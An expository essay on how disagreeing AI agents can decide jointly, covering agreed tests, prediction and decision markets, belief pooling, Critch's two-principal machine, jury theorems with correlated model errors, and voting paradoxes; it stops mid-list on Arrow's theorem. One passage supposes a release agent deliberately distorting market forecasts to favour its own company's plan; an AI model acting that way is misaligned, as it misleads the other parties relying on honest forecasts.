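Go is the fastest, Rust uses the least memory and TypeScript is the easiest to maintain. Further measurement won't settle the choice, because the agents now disagree about which of these criteria matters most.

Combining the columns into one score doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose the best language in each column earns 1 point and the others earn proportionally less, so that Rust gets 20/25, or 0.8, for speed. With equal weights, Rust scores 2.10, Go 1.94 and TypeScript 1.65. But Go wins if speed counts double, and TypeScript wins if maintenance does. Each agent can defend a set of weights that puts its own language first, so the agents end up disagreeing about the weights instead.

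Disputes about values sometimes depend on a further factual question. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* recommends testing the empirical assumptions on which moral and value disputes rest. People may care about memory only because servers cost money, and about maintenance only because engineers do. If one company pays for both, the agents can convert them into a yearly cost and look for the cheapest programming language. Their disagreement might then depend on how much traffic the service will get. But if one user pays for the servers and another for the engineers, the agents still have to decide whose costs count for more.

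### What makes a test fair

A contest can still settle a dispute, but the parties have to accept the criterion before they know the results. Otherwise, each can pick the column in the table above that suits them. Even this may not be enough if one party can predict the winner, as the Rust agent did in Anthropic's experiment. The others then have good reason to want someone with no favourite to choose the criterion.

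The outcome also has to be measurable, and the parties need to agree on what each result would mean. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. The release agents would have the same problem if they agreed that "the upgrade must be reasonably safe." They could avoid it by agreeing to "release now if no more than 10 of the 1,000 copied accounts break."

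The losing side must then be held to the result. None of the scientists whom Isch and colleagues questioned reported a defeat, even though they had agreed to their tests in advance. If one party walks away, Mellers and colleagues let the arbiter publish with the other party alone. Software agents could go further and give an arbiter control of the release channel, so that the winning plan takes effect whether or not the losing agents cooperate. This works only if the agents had the authority to accept the bet.

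Finally, a test is worth running only if its expected benefit exceeds the utility lost by running it. If agent 1 could decide alone, it would choose "now", with an expected utility of 8. Suppose a perfect test could reveal whether the release will fail. Agent 1 believes there is a 90% chance the test will show that the release will succeed, in which case it would release now and get 10, and a 10% chance the test will show that it will fail, in which case it would switch to "limited" and get 5. Its expected utility with the test is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so it should give up at most 1.5 units of utility to run the test. Running a test past Friday would lose far more than that, because the release window closes and every agent gets 0.

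If no practical test exists, the agents have only their separate estimates of 10%, 30% and 20%. They can take a majority vote on whether the release is safe enough, bet on it in a market, or try to combine the three numbers into one.

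## Can a group pool its beliefs and its values separately?

Betting and averaging both turn several estimates into one. If either works, a group could handle its factual and moral disagreements separately. It would combine its members' beliefs into a single set of probabilities and their values into a single measure of success, then choose the option with the highest expected score on that measure.

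In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government in which people "vote values, but bet beliefs". Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare that officials can calculate after the fact, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. A policy becomes law when the betting clearly indicates that it would increase expected welfare.

### How a market can choose a plan

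In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders give the event about a 70% chance, because anyone who thought the chance was 80% could expect to profit by buying, which would push the price up. Hanson points out that such markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its own printer sales.

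Comparing policies requires conditional bets, which are canceled if a stated condition isn't met. Suppose the three companies vote to call the release a success if 90% of customers still use the program six months later. (Agreeing on that measure may be as hard as choosing between speed and ease of maintenance.) They then open a market for each of the three plans. A trader might pay 75 cents for a contract on the "limited" plan that pays $1 if enough customers stay. If the companies choose another plan, the trader gets the 75 cents back. When trading closes, the companies choose the plan with the highest price.

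The traders can also be software agents. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses this kind of market to combine several agents' forecasts.

### Why the best forecast should not always win

The refunds give traders a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts A's chance at 60% and B's at 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, and would earn money by correcting a wrong price.

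If the expert honestly raises the forecast for A to 70%, the manager still hires B. The bets on A are then cancelled, so the expert earns nothing for the correction. But if the expert also lowers the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect to make money from improving the forecast for A. Nobody scores the false forecast for B, because B isn't hired.

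To remedy this, Chen and colleagues give every option some chance of being chosen and pay more for forecasts about unlikely options. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with 90% probability and the other developer with 10%. The market then divides each reward by the probability of the hire that was made. A forecast about the less likely developer earns ten times the usual reward but is scored only a tenth of the time, so its expected reward is the same as if the manager were certain to hire that developer. The expert no longer gains by changing whom the manager hires, and can expect to lose money on a false forecast of B.

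Chen and colleagues also proved that no payment scheme can avoid the randomness entirely. If two experts disagree only about an option the manager will never choose, whatever they report, no outcome can show which of them was right, so no reward can make each of them strictly prefer to tell the truth.

In the example, a 10% chance of hiring the weaker developer lowers the chance of finishing on time by one percentage point. Cutting that 10% chance to 1% would make mistakes rarer, but the market would have to multiply some rewards by 100 instead of 10. As the chance approaches zero, the most the manager might have to pay grows without limit. Reinstein and Song (2014), in *Listen to the market, hear the best policy decision*, similarly conclude that a policymaker who wants honest signals from investors must sometimes commit to ignoring them.

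Chen, Kash and Ruberry show that a decision maker can avoid this problem by asking a single expert to recommend an option instead of asking for forecasts of all of them. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that a fixed rule can also keep forecasts honest under certain conditions if everyone reports at the same time, without seeing the other reports. Software agents could easily submit sealed forecasts like these. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner and colleagues conclude from a laboratory experiment that manipulation may not matter much in practice, and that where it doesn't, always choosing the option with the best forecast leads to better decisions than randomising.

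Manipulation probably would matter for the release agents, however. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their rewards, not about which option wins. Agent 2 expects "limited" to be worth 9 to its company and "now" only 4, so it might accept a loss in the market to lower the forecast for "now". The companies would do better to buy forecasts from agents that have no stake in the release.

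### Prices can mistake a symptom for a cause

Prices may mislead even when traders are honest. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price reflects what tends to happen when a group chooses an option, which may differ from what the option causes. If the companies release immediately only when their private test logs look good, the price for "now" will be high partly because the logs were good.

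Letting the market make the decision does not automatically remove the problem. Dynomight imagines a market that flips whichever of two coins has the higher price and pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). A trader should value coin A at 60 cents. But if other traders are likely to find out which kind of coin B is, a contract on B is worth buying at almost any price below a dollar. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will flip A instead, and the trader will get a refund.

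One commenter replied that this reasoning breaks down for bids high enough to get coin B flipped, because the buyer can't then count on a refund. The prices may therefore be wrong for options that are unlikely to win but still show correctly which option is best. Randomising as Chen and colleagues suggest would also help. If the market sometimes flipped B even when its price was low, and scaled up the rewards to match the rarity of those flips, forecasters would have to account for B landing tails as well as heads, and an honest forecast for B would be 59%.

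### The Hylland–Zeckhauser theorem

A perfect market would still leave a deeper problem. Suppose a group pools its beliefs by any method at all, pools its values by another, and maximises expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, set out four conditions for such a procedure:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
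- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- The group adopts any belief that all its members share.
- The group never picks an option if another would be better for everyone, as each member judges it.

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs satisfies all four conditions, meaning the group must adopt one member's probabilities, whatever the others believe. Like Arrow's better-known theorem about voting, the result rules out a combination of conditions that each look harmless alone.

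An example shows why it is difficult to pool beliefs and values separately. Agents A and B are considering a plan whose results depend on whether event S happens. A gives S a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. Doing nothing is worth 0 to both.

| | If S happens | If S does not happen | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | +10 | −20 | +7, by A's beliefs |
| Agent B | −20 | +10 | +7, by B's beliefs |
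| Sum | −10 | −10 | −10, by any beliefs |

A's expected utility from the plan is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. B's is also 7, because its beliefs and utilities mirror A's, so both agents want the plan. But if the group averages their beliefs and adds their utilities, the plan's expected utility is −10 and the group rejects it.

Giving the agents' values unequal weights does not help. At the averaged probability of 0.5, each agent's expected utility is −5, so every weighted average is also −5. The group could use A's probabilities instead, but B's expected utility would then be −17, and the plan would score above zero only if A's values had more than 71% of the weight. If A's gains and losses were a tenth as large, A's values would need more than 96%. To approve every plan that both agents want, a group using A's probabilities would have to use only A's values too.

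According to Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, some writers responded by no longer requiring the group to respect unanimity, and others by no longer requiring it to be rational in the way its members are. Mongin tried letting the value of an outcome depend on which event occurs. The most general version of this approach removes the conflict, but an agent's choices then no longer reveal its probabilities. Relaxing the requirement on the group's rationality does not always remove the conflict. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a wider class of group preferences, including some that can take account of members' beliefs more flexibly.

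### Does every unanimous choice deserve respect?

The two agents agree on the plan in the table even though, whatever happens, one will lose twice as much as the other gains. They agree only because each expects the other to be the loser.

Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate it with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to dying, so each will fight only if he is more than 83% sure of winning, and they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the gentlemen's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, though they do not argue that society should stop it.

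Agents could run into the same problem when choosing a procedure. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), one camp supports an amendment and another opposes it, and both welcome a two-thirds rule because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. At least one camp must be wrong, so their agreement on the rule will end once the votes are counted.

Agents A and B each have reason to doubt the plan because the other wants it. A should ask why B wants a plan under which B will lose 20 if A is right about S. If they shared their evidence and both settled on 50%, they would both drop the plan. If they still disagreed after sharing everything they knew, there would be a stronger case for letting them go ahead, but only as a bet between two parties willing to risk their own stakes. That would not show that the plan was good for the group.

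Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to respect unanimity only between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. This includes a lottery with known odds but excludes the duel. The requirement holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. This removes the impossibility but does not determine the weights, and further conditions are needed to stop one member from getting all the weight.

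With equal weights, the release agents' estimates of 10%, 30% and 20% average to 20%. Suppose their utilities are on a common scale. At a 20% risk of failure, "now" is worth 6 to each agent, or 18 in total. "Tested" also totals 18, and "limited" totals 17. A slightly different way of combining the three estimates would break the tie between "now" and "tested".

### Averaging probabilities or multiplying them

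The usual alternative to averaging is geometric pooling. For three agents with equal weights, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possible outcome, takes the cube root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The cube root is about 0.182 for failure (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2) and about 0.796 for success (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). Rescaling gives an 18.6% probability of failure, which raises "now" to about 18.8, ahead of "tested".

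*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) argues for the geometric method because, with averaging, a group's decision can depend on whether the group pools first and then updates on new evidence, or its members update first and then pool. A rational agent updates by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world by how likely the evidence is in that state, and then rescales.

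Dietrich shows this with another duel. In state 1 the first gentleman is stronger, in state 2 the second is stronger, and in state 3 the second has a better weapon. The first gentleman gives these states probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Then both learn that there is no better weapon, which rules out state 3. The group's probability that the first gentleman will win is now as follows:

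| | Averaging | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Pool first, then update | 83% | 80% |
| Update first, then pool | 72% | 80% |

In this version, the second gentleman assigns dying a utility of 0, so the group's average utility is 0.5 if the first gentleman wins and −2 if the second does. The duel's expected utility is about +0.08 at 83% and −0.19 at 72%. A group that averages its members' beliefs could therefore approve or reject the duel on the same evidence. Geometric pooling avoids this because Bayes' rule and the pooling rule both work by multiplication, and the order of multiplication does not matter.

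Dietrich also thinks that Gilboa and colleagues' condition doesn't exclude all spurious agreement. Suppose everyone gives the same high probability to the claim that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think government advisers predicted harm and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probability of everything. He proves that, with this condition, only one family of rules updates by Bayes' rule and responds smoothly to small changes in members' preferences. These rules add up utilities and pool probabilities geometrically.

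Even a common view of what is possible may not prevent spurious agreement. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows people to consider a range of probabilities instead of committing to one, and shows that two politicians with the same range can still agree spuriously.

Geometric pooling has its own serious weakness, because the answer can depend on how finely the group divides up the possibilities. Suppose two agents both put the risk that a release fails at 20%, but one expects only a database fault and the other only a network fault. If they pool their probabilities of failure, they get 20%. If they pool the two faults separately, each fault gets zero because one of the agents gave it zero, and the group concludes that the release can't fail. Averaging gives 20% either way. Dietrich acknowledges this advantage of averaging, but notes that people's own probabilities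 also tend to shift when someone describes the possibilities in more detail.

For a single decision with a fixed list of outcomes, averaging the agents' probabilities is simpler and safer, because one agent's careless report of zero can't force the group's probability to zero. Agents that will keep learning and deciding together have more reason to pool geometrically.

### A machine with two principals

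Averaging and geometric pooling both produce a single set of group beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) instead considers a machine that keeps each principal's beliefs attached to that principal's values. The machine makes a series of decisions for two principals who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The principals must choose its policy in advance, and they want one that is Pareto-optimal when each judges it by their own beliefs.

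Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. An even split gives each a utility of 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

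A machine that gave Alice's and Bob's utilities fixed weights could not follow this policy. With roughly equal weights it would always split the cake, and with very unequal weights it would favour the same person whatever the colour. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead choose, at each step, the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂ × EU₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the principals' starting weights. P₁ is the probability, under principal 1's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given its actions. EU₁ is the action's expected utility under principal 1's beliefs and values. P₂ and EU₂ are defined the same way for principal 2.

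Suppose the principals start with equal weights of 0.5, and the machine observes an event that principal 1 had given a probability of 0.8 and principal 2 a probability of 0.2. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1, so principal 1's interests now have 80% of the weight. After a second such observation the ratio is 16 to 1, and after five such observations it is 1,024 to 1.

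The proof relies on an imaginary coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the world works as principal 1 believes and only principal 1's utility counts. If it lands tails, the same is true of principal 2. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule gives the shifting weights in the formula. A policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals exactly when it is the best policy in this imaginary setup for some choice of starting weights.

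*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the same theorem as a generalisation of an older one by Harsanyi. If the principals have the same beliefs, they predict every observation equally well, so the weights never change and the machine maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities. The theorem is consistent with Hylland and Zeckhauser's result because the machine never forms group beliefs separate from group values. The machine would accept the plan that gave agents A and B an expected 7 each.

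### When a poor forecaster loses its say

Company 3 might forecast customer traffic badly but still be right about what a second version would cost its help desk. Under Critch's rule, enough bad forecasts would leave its agent with almost no influence over decisions that affect the help desk. This could happen even if the forecasts were about something none of the companies cared about, as in the example of the cake's colour.

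Critch answers that the principals must accept this pattern or pass up gains they both expect. But those gains depend on contradictory beliefs. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, compared with 20 each from splitting the cake. By Gilboa and colleagues' standard, their agreement to bet is as spurious as the duel. Whether the machine should shift its weights therefore depends on whether its purpose is to carry out its principals' agreement or to do what is best for them as a group. Critch's theorem applies only to a machine meant to carry out the agreement.

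The companies that lose most will be the ones that were confident and wrong. A company that doubts its own forecasts could adopt another company's probabilities, which would keep their relative weights fixed. The companies could also agree that no one's weight may fall below, say, 20%. Each would give up some of the gain it expects, but none could lose all its influence through bad forecasting. Critch's theorem does not determine the starting weights. Giving principal 2 no weight is also Pareto-optimal, and Critch leaves it to bargaining to rule this out. He also leaves open how to stop principals from misreporting their beliefs and values.

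Even a bet that everyone welcomed may be hard to enforce. Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing and would rather split the cake. Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the principals' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case in which principals keep some control over the machine for future work.

Companies that employ agents usually keep that control. If company 3's weight fell to 1%, it could replace its agent or leave the joint project, and the others would know this when they made the deal. Giving an arbiter control of the release channel would prevent company 3 from blocking one release, but not from leaving before the next. Without a stronger commitment, the companies can safely bet only as much as the loser would give up to stay in the group.

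## Does a majority of AI agents find the right answer?

Voting requires less of agents than betting or reporting probabilities, because each agent only has to name an answer. Suppose the three release agents disagree about whether the upgrade would break more than 10 of the 1,000 old accounts, and they don't have time to run the test before Friday. The question has a right answer, and the agents could accept whichever answer at least two of them give.

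Condorcet gave the best-known argument for doing so in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. For n members it is

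P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of n, and the sum runs over every k larger than n/2.

If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With five such agents it is right 68.3% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. But if each agent is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single agent. With three independent agents that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more such agents lowers that figure further.

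### When agents make the same mistakes

If one agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of three perfect copies is also right 60% of the time, because the copies always vote alike. If three agents with the same accuracy answered independently, their majority would be right 64.8% of the time. Partial overlap removes part of that gain. If the agents answered identically on half the questions and independently on the rest, with 60% accuracy on both halves, the majority would be right 62.4% of the time.

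Agents that never communicate can still cast correlated votes, because they may all read the same misleading test log. If the logs mislead most agents about one release in ten, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, even in a huge group of otherwise competent agents.

Language models have much in common, including much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if their errors had been random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies. The pattern is similar in forecasting, which is closer to the release agents' task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to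 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such overlap costs a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

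effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The average correlation r between two models' errors was 0.391, so the panel's nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel's best member scored 71.8% alone, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel.

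In this experiment, an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, who were often divided. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. That objection does not apply to mathematics. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, about 5%. No voting rule could have scored above 95%, because a vote can only select an answer that some member gave.

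Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. A small invented example shows why. Agents A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions, and the table lists who gets each one wrong in two different groups:

| | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| Question 2 | B and C | A |
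| Question 3 | A and C | B |
| Question 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, each agent makes two mistakes and each pair of agents has one mistake in common. In the first group, at least one agent is right on every question, but the majority is right on only one of the four. In the second group, all three agents are wrong on question 1, but the majority is right on the other three. Since the two groups match on individual and pairwise mistakes, a designer who wants to know how often a panel's majority is right has to test the whole panel.

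### Giving better agents more weight

Equal votes also waste information when some agents are known to be better. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the first agent.

*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) restates the classical result that, in a choice between two options, the best weight for an agent's vote is proportional to ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the agent's accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4, so it takes six of the weaker agents to outvote the stronger one. An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

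In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend this to questions with K options. Their "Optimal Weight" rule gives an agent with accuracy x a weight of ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x)). They prove that no other rule does better if the agents' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. If all agents are equally accurate, the rule reduces to an ordinary majority vote.

The agents' accuracies are hard to know without an answer key. Ai and colleagues infer them from how often the agents agree with one another across many questions. A second algorithm, "Inverse Surprising Popularity", uses the same record of agreement directly to predict each agent's vote from the answers that the other agents did not give. It then chooses the option whose actual vote count most exceeds the prediction. Suppose two agents are always right and two answer by tossing a coin. When both coin-tossers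 are wrong, the vote is tied. The algorithm still picks the right answer, because the reliable agents always match each other, while a coin-tosser matches any other agent only half the time.

Two copies of a bad model would match each other just as reliably, however, so agreement is a poor guide to accuracy exactly where errors are shared. In practice the gains were small. With four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4), the accuracies were:

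| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

A group needs an answer key to pick its best single model, and it won't always have one. On exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy only from 17% to 25%. Even weights that Kohli calculated from the correct answers closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent panel.

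### Voting compared with consensus

Agents can also talk until they accept a common answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision protocols in groups of three agents, each playing a different expert. The agents ran on Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Three of the protocols were forms of consensus, in which the agents revise a solution until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accept it. In the other four, the agents discussed the problem and then voted on the proposed solutions. They cast one vote each, ranked the solutions, divided up to 25 points among them, or approved as many as they liked. The smaller model's average scores were as follows, leaving out approval voting:

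| Task | One agent, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Knowledge: MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Knowledge: GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning: SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning: StrategyQA (several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning: MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus did better than voting on all three knowledge tasks, by 2.8 points on average. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that repeated checking by several agents catches small factual errors. Voting did better on reasoning by 13.2 points, but almost all of that lead came from two tasks. Voting may have helped on reasoning because it preserves several lines of argument. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, since agents often approved every solution.

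These results are weak evidence for a general rule because the voting groups also talked for longer than the consensus groups. The voting groups had to talk for three rounds before they could vote and took 3.38 rounds on average, while the consensus groups took 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, and adding agents slightly raised it.

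*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis that appeared online in July 2026, is a longer, earlier version of this work, not a replication. It also includes a mathematics task and protocols in which one agent acts as judge. Consensus again did better on knowledge tasks, while voting and judging did better on tasks that required logic. Smaller models gained much more from working in groups than larger ones, so the differences may not be as large with the models of late 2026.

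### What debate adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, debate does not raise an agent's expected accuracy. Their model resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. Each agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. In a round of debate, every agent sees all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each.

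On average three of the five answers are right, so the new urn has an average of six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. A lucky round with four right answers raises the figure to 70%, and an unlucky one with two lowers it to 50%. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value equals its current one, as it does here. A vote would be right 68.3% of the time before the debate but only 66.7% after one round, because the agents then share the same lucky or unlucky draw.

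The proof assumes that agents answer at random in proportion to their beliefs, that they update by counting answers, and that the average belief among the agents they observe equals their own. Identical agents who all see one another satisfy the third assumption. The second is the most doubtful, because it rules out the main reason for holding a debate, which is that an agent might read a better argument and change its mind. Jiang and colleagues' consultants compared their reasons conflict by conflict, which the urn model leaves out.

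Choi and colleagues' experiments nevertheless fit the model well. With five agents and seven sets of questions, voting without debate averaged 76.9% accuracy for a small Qwen model and 72.4% for a small Llama model. The best form of debate averaged 73.8% and 69.9%, respectively. Debate improved when agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, but its average stayed slightly below that of voting alone. When agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate did beat voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%.

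Debate can help much more when one agent is far stronger than the other. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 3% to 54% when it read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also read the small model's reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 72%.

If agents do exchange answers, the group also has to decide when to count them. In one of Ruan and colleagues' examples, three agents first answer a problem with 17, 17 and 13, so the majority answer is 17, which is wrong. After the agents read one another's reasoning, their answers become 13, 17 and 13. Ruan and colleagues propose accepting an answer only if enough agents support it for several rounds in a row. If two agents must agree for two rounds, 17 loses its majority in the second round and 13 is accepted in the third. This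 rule filters out brief majorities, but agents can still share a mistake for many rounds or settle on one answer because they conform.

### Reading a split vote

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that disagreement is normal even in an ideal panel, though a person who sees the individual votes may take it as a sign that the method has failed. The paper calls dissent visible if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet dissent is visible about 61% of the time.

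As a panel of advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens from 6 advisers at 60% accuracy and from 14 at 70%. At 80% or above, it never happens. The threshold is 80% because each extra adviser in a large panel multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the chance of no split by roughly p, where p is each adviser's accuracy. These factors are equal when p = 0.8.

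A majority is still less reliable when the vote is close. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Too little disagreement can also be a warning that the judges are not independent. Nine independent judges as accurate as Kohli's would all be correct on about 3% of items, but Kohli's were all correct on 29% and all wrong on 5%. Easy questions can produce some of that unanimity, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

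### When no answer is correct

All of this holds only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on how the group votes. The release agents' question about the old accounts has one, and so would the question of whether a plan meets a standard the companies had already agreed on.

Once the agents choosing among "now", "limited" and "tested" disagree only about values, there may be no fact that would make agent 3's vote for "tested" correct or incorrect for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some moral questions may have correct answers, though philosophers dispute this. Unless this choice has a correct answer, there is no probability p of voting correctly to put into Condorcet's formula, and a larger majority shows only that more agents want the plan. The companies would then need another reason to accept the result of a vote.

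## What can a vote settle when there is no right answer?

One such reason is fairness. A vote can give each company an equal say, and a company that loses this time may win the next. With only two plans, majority rule is a fair method because it treats all voters alike and both plans alike. With three, each plan may have a majority against it.

### A majority against every plan

Agent 1 ranks the release plans "now", "limited", "tested". Agent 2 ranks them "limited", "tested", "now", and agent 3 ranks them "tested", "now", "limited". If they vote on two plans at a time, the results are as follows:

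| Vote | For the first plan | For the second plan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "now" against "limited" | Agents 1 and 3 | Agent 2 | now |
| "limited" against "tested" | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | limited |
| "tested" against "now" | Agents 2 and 3 | Agent 1 | tested |

This is a majority cycle, which Condorcet discovered. Each agent has a consistent ranking, but the group as a whole does not.

The agents could stop after two votes, but then the order of voting would decide the result. If they start with "now" against "limited", "now" wins and then loses to "tested". Whichever plan is left out of the first vote wins the second, so an agent that sets the order can choose the plan.

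No rule that treats the agents alike and the plans alike can pick a single winner from these rankings. Suppose such a rule picks "now". In all three rankings, replace "now" with "limited", "limited" with "tested", and "tested" with "now". The rule should then pick "limited", since only the names have changed. But the new ballots are the same three rankings, cast by different agents, so the rule should also still pick "now". The rule can avoid this contradiction only by declaring a three-way tie.

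The cycle depends on agent 3, which ranks the middle plan last to spare its company's help desk. If the other companies took over the extra support work, agent 3 might rank the plans "tested", "limited", "now", and "limited" would then beat both of the others. Preferences are called single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option.

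### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn members' rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions:

- **Any preferences:** the rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- **A real ranking:** the result may contain ties but not cycles.
- **Unanimity:** if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
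- **No dictator:** there is no member whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- **Independence:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how its members rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are at least two voters and three options, no rule satisfies all five. Each common method gives up at least one:

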